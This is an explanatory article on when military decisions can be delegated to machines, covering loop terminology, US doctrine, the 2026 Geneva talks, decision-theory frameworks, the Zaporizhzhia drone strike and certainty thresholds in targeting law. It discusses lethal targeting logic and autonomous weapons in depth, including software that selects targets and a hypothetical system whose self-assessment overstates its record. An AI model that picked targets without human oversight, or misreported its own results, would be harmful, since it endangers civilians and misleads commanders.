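# When there is enough information to delegate a military decision to a machine

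## What it means to hand a military decision to a machine

Delegating a military decision to a machine means giving it the authority to decide without a person confirming the choice at the time. Armed forces already do this in narrow cases, such as ship defences that fire automatically on incoming missiles, but people still make most other decisions about force. Software that recognises objects in video and radar returns has widened the range of decisions a machine could make.

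When a system reports a target, someone must decide whether it may act on its own report or has to wait for a person. The commander usually makes that decision before launch, through the system's orders and settings, and so has to judge a whole run of reports before anyone has seen them. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) records his condition that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence has to rest on information, and it is hard to say how much and what kind.

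### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's role in the machine's action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the machine. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. If the operator does not respond, a machine with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

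An operator's position relative to the loop can change while the equipment stays the same. An operator with a stop button and four minutes to use it is on the loop. If the same operator has only half a second, the button is useless and the operator is out of the loop, even if the manual classifies the role differently.

All three arrangements appear in the revised US doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates the action and a person monitors it, and says the speed of future war may require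 "completely autonomous systems". The revision includes new material on civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

The doctrine uses "in the loop" more narrowly than most people do. In ordinary usage, the phrase covers both a person who starts an attack and a person who approves a machine's proposal, though they do quite different work. A Pentagon official, responding to the Bloomberg report, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". An attack involves many decisions, so the meaning of that statement depends largely on which ones the Pentagon counts as critical.

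### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release in support of a treaty, describes how software identifies a target in data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and the weapon then fires or releases its payload without an operator reviewing the choice. A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. NDTV reports that the Pentagon classed the network of AI agents it announced in June 2026 as decision support, and said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

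The same recognition software, with no change to its code, can be part of an autonomous weapon if its output is connected to the release of a munition, or decision support if its output goes to an analyst's screen. This is one reason why a label on the software settles little. Officials have trouble even with the label. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

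### An attack, step by step

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a drone patrols an area of roads and farmland and classifies the vehicles it sees. One vehicle in 50 is a mobile missile launcher, and the rest are lorries, buses and farm machinery. The drone's software recognises 95% of the launchers, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles as launchers.

The base rate, 1 in 50, is the share of real targets among the things the system looks at. The other two figures describe separate kinds of error. A wrongful strike is an attack on something that was not a lawful or intended target, such as a bus that the drone's software flagged. A missed threat occurs when, for example, a launcher drives past unflagged and nobody engages it. The commander most wants to know the chance that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher, and neither percentage is that chance.

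American forces commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each step requires at least one decision, and a drone could make some of these decisions without a human.

Finding means noticing something worth a closer look. A commander chooses the area to search, but the software filters what is found there. If an analyst sees only the vehicles that the software flags, nobody checks the ones it excludes. The unit has already delegated that choice to the software, even if a person approves every shot.

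Fixing an object means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. The classifier is used mainly at this step, where the decision is, for example, whether a long vehicle under a tarpaulin counts as a launcher.

Tracking a vehicle also requires decisions. If the vehicle goes under a bridge with four others, someone or something has to decide which of the five that come out is the one the drone was following. A mistake here attaches a correct identification to the wrong lorry, and making the classifier at the previous step more accurate will not fix it. Someone or something also has to decide whether to keep the drone on this vehicle, since it is not looking for others while it follows this one.

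Targeting, the decision whether to attack the vehicle, with what, and when, raises most of the serious legal and moral questions. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians and to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Even if the vehicle is correctly identified as a launcher, it may be next to a clinic, and the officer must still judge whether the harm from an attack would be excessive. That judgement is harder than identifying the launcher, and the drone's camera may provide no evidence for it.

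Engaging a target means releasing the weapon. With many weapons, a person or the software can still divert or abort the strike after release, for example if a bus pulls up beside the target. Delegating the job of watching for such changes and making this last decision is separate from delegating approval of the launch.

Assessment after a strike covers whether the weapon hit, whether it destroyed the vehicle, and whether the software had identified the vehicle correctly. The result immediately informs the decision whether to strike again, and it later becomes part of the system's performance record. If software assesses its own strikes and records a burning lorry as a destroyed launcher, the error counts as a success, and the record will overstate the system's performance to the next commander who checks it.

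The pressure to delegate comes largely from the time these steps take. NDTV reports that in the revised targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the interval between detecting something and firing at it. Each human confirmation lengthens that interval.

### Decisions that are not strikes

Many of the decisions a military force could delegate do not involve firing a weapon. For example, after an explosion wounds thirty soldiers, software could rank them for evacuation using their pulse, blood pressure and oxygen readings, and a helicopter could take the first six. The software supports the decision if a medic reads the ranking and then chooses who goes, but it makes the decision if the ranking goes straight to the crew loading the helicopter. An error could harm the force's own soldiers, and it may go unnoticed because internal bleeding does not always show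 in the readings.

Mistakes in rerouting aircraft usually do less harm. If a system wrongly diverts a transport plane around a storm, or around a radar that has just switched on, it will usually waste some fuel and an hour, and the pilot can often turn back. But a diversion towards an unmapped air defence battery could lose the aircraft. Armed forces also use AI for equipment maintenance and supply lines, as WTOP News notes, and few people object to that. The same questions still apply: how often the system is right, what information it lacks, and how much harm its mistakes do.

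### The American directive

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by WTOP News. A weapon can comply without a person approving every attack, because a commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by choosing where and when to activate the weapon and against what kind of target.

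The 2023 wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies until the department replaces it, and a revision is on its way. In a memorandum issued in early June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and required an updated directive. The memorandum also sets a general standard that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as summarised in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). By early November the Pentagon had set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays a Guardian report.

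That wording is part of the background to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Because the directive permits autonomous weapons under conditions, a promise of lawful use would not have given Anthropic what it asked for. The company sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and to label the firm a supply chain risk.

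### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States agree that the existing law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons, but there are almost no binding rules written specifically for them. States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework with 128 parties. It takes decisions by consensus, so in practice any party can block a text.

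Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A wider group of 50 states, led by Ireland, had asked in October for 25 days of expert negotiation during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of it, Bot Mutiny reports. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted binding law.

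Supporters of rules for autonomous weapons first raise the question of responsibility. The law of armed conflict places its obligations on states and individuals, not machines, and supporters see a gap in accountability when a machine picks the target. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, in The Straits Times, gives this account of their case from the chair of the expert talks. The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, may not follow a predictable path. It would ban weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrict all others.

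Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States says guidelines would be enough because humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Russia, India and Turkey support that position. Critics say that countries developing these weapons want to avoid restrictions on them. Both explanations can be true, and a country's interest in avoiding restrictions does not refute its legal argument. A commander who releases a drone that cannot tell buses from launchers may well break existing law already, but that law sets no numerical standard for how reliable the drone must be.

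Some governments' positions are hard to establish. Bot Mutiny counts France and Germany among the 50 states that sought a negotiating mandate. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul* instead groups them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which opposed new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Both outlets were relaying the Guardian, about two weeks apart, and the discrepancy is unresolved. China abstained in October when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations, but according to Antena 3, a month later it supported a new protocol or was at least open to one.

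The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that in that October vote, 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a resolution on the subject in December 2024, but the two votes are only loosely comparable because the earlier resolution set up a meeting and did not call for negotiations.

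The conference worked by consensus, so 163 votes were not enough to decide the outcome. It ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the last night of drafting Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed by half past three in the morning. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies also reported the softer wording and the lack of a commitment to binding rules. Anews reports that government experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five years and a non-binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament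 chief, said that a binding text was still possible.

The draft that states were discussing in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is close to the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer about to launch the drone could accept either phrase and still not know how many buses the classifier may flag before its flags are too unreliable to justify firing, or whether one judgement before take-off can cover every vehicle the drone will meet.

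## How one decision divides between person and machine

The targeting step alone in a decision to attack combines several judgements, which people and software can share. Someone will probably ask whether the drone that hunts missile launchers is autonomous, as if either a person or a machine had to make the whole decision.

### Four steps in one choice

*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) divides every decision to use force into four steps. The decision-maker lists the alternatives, sets out the possible results of each, estimates how likely each result is under each alternative, and decides how much each result is worth. The decision-maker can then choose by arithmetic, multiplying the value of each result by its probability, adding up the products for each alternative, and taking the alternative with the highest total, or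 expected utility.

Their example is a fighter pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system. She can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is riskier but more likely to succeed. Either way, she may or may not destroy the system and may or may not survive, so each alternative has four possible results. The officers give no probabilities, and the figures in this table are invented.

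| Result | Long range | Close in |
|---|---|---|
| System destroyed, pilot survives | 49% | 72% |
| System destroyed, pilot dies | 1% | 8% |
| System intact, pilot survives | 49% | 16% |
| System intact, pilot dies | 1% | 4% |

A commander might score the destruction of the missile system at 100 points and the pilot's death at minus 200. The close attack destroys the system 80% of the time and kills the pilot 12% of the time, so it scores 80 − 24 = 56. The long-range attack destroys the system 50% of the time and kills the pilot 2% of the time, so it scores 50 − 4 = 46, and the pilot should go in close. If the commander instead scores the pilot's death at minus 500, the close attack scores 20 and the long-range attack scores 40, so she should stay back. The two attacks score the same at minus 300. The probabilities are the same in every case, and a better sensor could not determine whether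 the pilot's life is worth two missile systems or five.

DeWees and colleagues give the first three steps mainly to machines. Real combat offers far more alternatives and results than this example, and they expect software to search them better than people can and find options nobody had considered. People also estimate probabilities badly. They go by how easily an example comes to mind, neglect base rates, and mostly fail to combine even two conditional probabilities correctly. DeWees and colleagues would still have people suggest starting points and correct estimates skewed by unrepresentative training data, but they want those corrections to stay small.

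They leave value judgments to people alone, because these require weighing lives against a military objective. Even a commander who knew for certain that the mission would succeed and the pilot would die could struggle to decide. In their view, whoever sets the values remains responsible for the resulting choice.

That person does not have to be present when the software uses the values. In another of their examples, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. She should be indifferent between destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two carriers for two jets, since both come to 1,000. If she strongly prefers one outcome, the scores do not match her values and she needs to change them. Once the scores are settled, a subordinate, or potentially an autonomous machine, can act in her absence. A weapon could therefore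 follow human values in this sense and still attack without anyone's approval at the time.

### Stages and levels of automation

The four steps leave out how the pilot learned of the missile system and who guides the weapon after she fires. An older scheme from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, covers both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level.

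The levels come from a ten-point list. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 10 it acts without involving the person. On its own, the list suggests that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan, who helped devise it, said in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected.

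Level 5 is roughly what people mean by a human in the loop, and level 6 by a human on the loop. Both terms describe only how someone chooses the action, not how much the machine has done with the information beforehand or what it does afterwards. Outlook India notes that they are not agreed legal categories.

Three systems from recent wars show how much the terms leave unspecified. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described an interceptor that can guide itself and attack incoming Shahed-type drones once an operator has selected the target and ordered it to engage. Israel has reportedly used a system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, quote a user who spent 20 seconds on each target and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military, however, maintains that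 analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. The third system, according to Ukrainian investigators, is a Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

| Stage | Ukrainian interceptor | Lavender, by its user's account | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Medium: sensors and operator | High: software sifts data | High: onboard camera |
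| Analysing it | Low: operator judges what the object is | High: software picks out suspects | High: software recognises objects |
| Choosing the target | Low: operator selects | Medium: software proposes, a person approves | High: software selects an object at a site people chose |
| Carrying out the attack | High: interceptor guides itself | Low: people carry out the strike | High: drone guides itself |

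These ratings are rough readings of public accounts, and the interceptor's rating for acquiring information is a guess. If low to medium counts as one point of difference and low to high as two, the interceptor and Lavender differ by six points, the interceptor and the Zaporizhzhia drone by five, and Lavender and the drone by three. Leaving out the guessed row reduces the first two differences to five and four. Either way, the two systems with a human in the loop differ more from each other than either does from the autonomous one.

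The count gives every stage equal weight, although an army may reasonably care more about who chooses the target than about who steers. But the interceptor's operator and Lavender's user do such different jobs that we learn little about either from knowing that both are in the loop.

Automating one stage also changes the work that remains. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than with either form of automation. They responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, which is one of the study's arguments for leaving release to the pilot. The tracking and monitoring results do not establish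 whether pilots released weapons at the right targets.

### Deciding in the design

When an attack moves too fast for human approval to be useful, people can still make the judgement earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that people should make their most consequential decisions when they design a system. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but provides little other information. Any white van that soldiers or drones see may be carrying explosives or may be harmless.

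The usual case for leaving the decision to a person is that people can read the context, such as how the van moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. Santoro replies that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for a decision about killing. Some think combat is too varied for any training data, but he argues that a situation too new for the model will probably be too new for a hurried operator as well.

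Whoever decides whether to attack the van risks either letting a bomb through or destroying a plumber's van, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro wants the armed forces to decide in advance how to balance these risks, in line with doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, such as a gradual change in what it attacked, and step in if it was, but they would not be the main safeguard against individual mistakes.

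His argument about the balance of errors is stronger than his argument about cues. Two operators with different tolerances for risk would treat the same van differently, and the people who use that road have no reason to accept the difference. But his case against overriding the machine concerns an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier at a checkpoint who has just spoken to the driver has more information than the system, and better design beforehand could not have supplied it.

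### Deciding in the orders

Designers work long before a mission and cannot know its details, but the commander who writes the orders knows many of them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that the commander prepare and sign an "advance control directive", which sets out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want once they can no longer decide for themselves.

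The directive is signed after long preparation, in which commanders, lawyers, engineers and operational experts take the system through simulated missions. They slow the simulation down for a fast cyber defence and speed it up for an undersea vehicle on a long patrol, so that people can follow what each machine does. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive, including the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, and who is responsible for which functions. Commanders must also decide what the machine will leave undone, for example whether an uncrewed vessel that comes across a stranded boat should give away its position to help.

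Devitt compares a commander's signature to a patient's directive. The directive is invalid if misleading or insufficient information led the patient to choose something they would otherwise have refused. Similarly, she argues, a commander who received only partial information, selected to serve someone's agenda, has not decided freely enough to bear moral responsibility for what the system does.

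She also admits there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover the situation that arises. She replies that commanders can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system will not depart from what was agreed. That may be enough for intercepting missiles over open sea, but it helps less in a town, where a machine that keeps following its instructions after the situation has changed fails in the same way as the medical directives. Proportionality is especially hard to settle in advance, because a commander has to judge it in the circumstances of the attack.

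Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. In their fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

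The vehicle slows down for dust on the track without asking for approval, because this adds 2–3% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports the problem, but its message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has started it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. But the limit also failed to constrain the vehicle the first time it mattered. The commander had not specified what the vehicle should do if nobody answered, so the software decided that too. Taking the detour was probably right, since waiting could have killed the soldier, but the story also includes no ambush on the new route. Because the episode is invented, it cannot show how often a real machine would interpret its commander's intent correctly.

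In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that shape every automated decision.

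The paper describes the idea in terms borrowed from signal processing. A(f) represents the machine's behaviour, sorted by how quickly its components change. The slow components include the purpose of the mission and policy limits, and the fast ones include reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(f). For the launcher-hunting drone, the weights might preserve the full strength of an order to avoid a clinic while weakening a sudden switch to a new target.

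The proposal is still far from an engineering method. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of an order or derive the weights from what a commander wants, and they report no trial. They define S(f) in the text as the system's realised behaviour but label it "supervisory constraints" in their diagram. According to INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a companion piece on the same model, risk rises when human engagement weakens, and not simply because autonomy increases. That warning is hard to reconcile with a design in which encoded guidance takes over as direct human involvement falls.

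### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August a New York Times investigation reported that software had selected the drone's final target. Semafor's summary, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop".

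The deaths and the explosion are well established. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. There is also good evidence that Russia has put small computers capable of running recognition software into its drones. The newspaper's reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, inside each of two other drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product.

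The claim that the drone was autonomous rests on what Ukrainian officials and specialists concluded from the wreckage. Their evidence, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. The specialists also found terrain images on an unencrypted computer, and code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The code matters most because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route.

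The claims that software chose the target on 6 July and that the target was a propane tank are therefore both inferences. The New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The two drones its reporters saw had failed to explode. Rzeczpospolita places them in earlier attacks, while Meduza appears to place them in the fatal one. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian system. Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed, but The Insider's version omits the condition.

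If the Ukrainian account is right, people still made more of the decision than "fully autonomous" suggests. They chose the petrol station and trained the software to look for certain kinds of object. The software then picked out one object at the site. If anyone weighed a fuel tank's military value against the lives of people standing near it, they did so before launch. The drone reportedly failed to get round a building during the attack, and more accurate recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented that.

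A person asked only to confirm the tank as the target might have changed nothing, since people had already decided to attack the station. A person with live video and the power to abort might have noticed the three civilians or avoided the wall. The drone's reported autonomy mattered because it removed that possibility.

### Values in the list of options

Values also affect the steps that DeWees and colleagues would give to machines, because whoever lists the options influences the choice. The pilot hunting the missile system might have a third option, which is to wait for an aircraft that can jam its radar and then go in close. Suppose this gives her a 75% chance of destroying the system and a 3% chance of dying. It scores 69 points if the commander puts her death at minus 200, and 60 if the commander puts it at minus 500, so it beats both original options either way. If the software leaves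 it out, perhaps because its designers assumed that delay was always bad, it cannot be chosen, whatever scores the commander assigns.

The list of results can also hide value judgements. None of the pilot's four results mentions bystanders. A commander may give a child's death an enormous negative score, but the score won't affect the calculation if no result on the list includes a child's death. Even the probabilities depend on a judgement about what counts as success, for example whether a missile system out of action for one day counts as destroyed.

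DeWees and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that machines have to make assumptions and pick starting points, and they want human imagination to help there. They would also require developers to show that the lists and estimates do not favour "wanton destruction". Staff planning tomorrow's attack have time to look through a list and add to it. When decisions take seconds, people have to test beforehand how the software builds its lists, including whether it offers waiting and doing nothing as options and whether it counts bystanders. They would also have to decide which alternatives and results the software must always consider, and what each result is worth.

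### The case for a plain rule

Dividing a decision this finely makes any rule about it harder to enforce. An investigator can start with whoever approved the attack if a person must approve each one. After a divided system hits a bus, the error may have to be traced through an engineer's training data, a committee's balance of errors, a commander's scores and an operator who was watching for trends, and each of these people can blame the others. Hill and Gerras quote a 2023 reassurance from Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force."

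Her statement is weaker than a rule requiring human approval, because the human responsible can be a commander who launched an autonomous weapon hours earlier.

Santoro responds to the worry about responsibility by pointing out that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. He would extend those distinctions to the people who design, buy and deploy a system, so that an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed established procedures. An investigator could examine the scores that DeWees and colleagues want commanders to document and the directive that Devitt wants them to sign.

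Hill and Gerras doubt that the plain rule would hold in heavy fighting. When recommendations arrive faster than people can assess them, they expect users to approve many at once, defer too readily to the machine, or change its settings without permission. The force could keep reporting a human in the loop long after that person had lost track of what the approvals covered. They base this mostly on reasoning about stress and a comparison with a television comedy set in a chocolate factory, but the testimony about Lavender suggests the danger is real.

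An armed force could combine the two approaches by requiring a named person's approval whenever time allows and a signed record of the earlier choices in every case. Outsiders would still find the approval rule easier to understand. Checking that an adversary had followed it would be hard, though checking the values inside the adversary's software would usually be harder. Ukrainian specialists could read the target categories in the recovered drone computer because nobody had encrypted it.

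## How much certainty an attack requires

When information is doubtful, a commander risks a wrongful strike if she attacks and a missed threat if she holds back. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm each error would do. The action threshold is the probability of being right above which attacking is better than holding back.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a vehicle really is a missile launcher, W the cost of a wrongful strike, and M the cost of a missed threat. If the drone attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. If it holds back, it lets a launcher go with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Attacking is better when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which rearranges to:

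p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

Suppose the commander thinks destroying a bus would be 20 times as bad as letting a launcher go. With W at 20 and M at 1, the drone should attack only if p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Now suppose a warship's radar picks up a possible missile over open sea. Firing at a flock of birds wastes some ammunition, but ignoring a missile could sink the ship. With W at 1 and M at 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the ship should fire even at an object that is almost certainly harmless.

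The thresholds also move when the surroundings change. All the costs in this table are invented.

| Situation | W | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a public road | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Same drone, when a launcher could be about to fire on a city | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Ship on open sea, possible missile | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Same ship near an airliner's route | 100 | 50 | 67% |

A report with a 60% chance of being right would be more than enough for the ship on open sea but far too weak for the drone over the road. The amount of information that counts as enough therefore varies between decisions, and it may vary during a single flight. If a drone attacks whenever its confidence passes one fixed threshold, the harm of wrongly attacking relative to wrongly holding fire is treated as the same over an empty valley and outside a school. Santoro's proposal to settle the balance of errors in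 advance would need a rule for changing that balance from place to place.

The derivation assumes that a correct attack does no unwanted harm, which is false if bystanders are near the target. If a strike on a real launcher would do them harm C, the expected harm from attacking is (1 − p)W + pC, and the threshold becomes W/(W + M − C). In the road example, a C of 0.5 raises the threshold from 95.2% to 97.6%. Once C is as large as M, no probability is high enough. The launcher beside a clinic may be such a case. In law, the rule of proportionality covers this harm, separately from doubt about the target's identity.

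### Verification and doubt in the law

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main legal rules on uncertainty. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law.

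A commander who is certain enough to meet the action threshold may still have to keep checking, because Article 57 requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target. If her threshold is 95% and she is 97% sure, she should still use another camera if it could settle the matter in a minute at no risk. What is feasible depends on the time and resources she has. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats a failure to check old intelligence before the Minab strike as a separate violation from hitting a school.

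Read literally, Articles 50 and 52 would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Armies have never fought that way, as Schmitt and Schauss point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). The protocol's drafters argued about how much doubt should stop an attack but did not settle the question. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. Under Britain's 2004 military manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops.

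Many lawyers rely instead on the judgement of a reasonable commander. In a manual on air and missile warfare, a group of experts wrote that doubt should stop an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hold back in the same or similar circumstances. A court can apply this test afterwards, based on what the commander knew or should have known at the time. The test is less useful to an engineer who has to set, months beforehand, the level of certainty a drone needs before it attacks.

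The law sets a lower limit by forbidding attacks based on speculation alone, and that limit can conflict with the formula. If W is 20 and M is 980, the threshold is 2%, but a 2% chance that a house is a command post is hardly more than a guess. The ship on open sea avoids this problem only because anything it fires at by mistake is likely to be a flock of birds.

The US Law of War Manual changed its position in 2023 on doubt about whether a target is protected. An earlier text warned that fighters might exploit a presumption of civilian status by mixing with civilians, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian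 Status* objects that the new rule is stricter than the law requires. Lawfare sets out the contrary argument that the previous edition had already come close to stating the presumption.

Under the new text, a commander who knows nothing about a vehicle may not attack it. She still decides in good faith how much information she needs to overcome the presumption. Designers would have to give a drone an equivalent default. If its classifier must label every vehicle either a launcher or a lorry, they would have to add an "uncertain" output and make the drone hold fire whenever the classifier produces it.

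American policy has sometimes required more certainty than the law does. In 2013 the White House required that counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields meet a standard of "near certainty", both about the target and that no non-combatants would be harmed. It did not define near certainty as a number. A threshold of 95% would imply that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, and a threshold of 99% would imply that it is 99 times as bad. Because the standard applied to each condition separately, the chance that both held could be lower. If each condition is 95% likely to hold and the two are independent, both hold only about 90% of the time.

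American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq worked under a looser standard called positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. Under the formula, one reason for the difference is that M is usually smaller for a suspect far from any battlefield. He may be dangerous, but he is seldom about to shoot at the people deciding whether to attack him.

### Corn's quantum of information

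In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn (2012), a law professor and former US Army officer, tried to define the reasonable commander's task more precisely. He borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American police need only modest grounds to stop and frisk someone in the street, but stronger grounds for a more serious intrusion. Corn would likewise make the amount of information an attacker needs, which he calls the quantum, depend on the risk of a mistake.

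| Proposed target | Information required |
|---|---|
| Enemy troops, equipment and bases | Reasonable suspicion: a specific fact, read with military experience |
| Places and objects presumed civilian | Probable cause: a fair probability |
| Civilians believed to be taking part in the fighting | Preponderance: more likely than not |

Corn proposes a fourth, higher tier of certainty for attacks on suspected terrorists outside an active war zone. It is similar to the "clear and convincing" evidence that some American court cases require.

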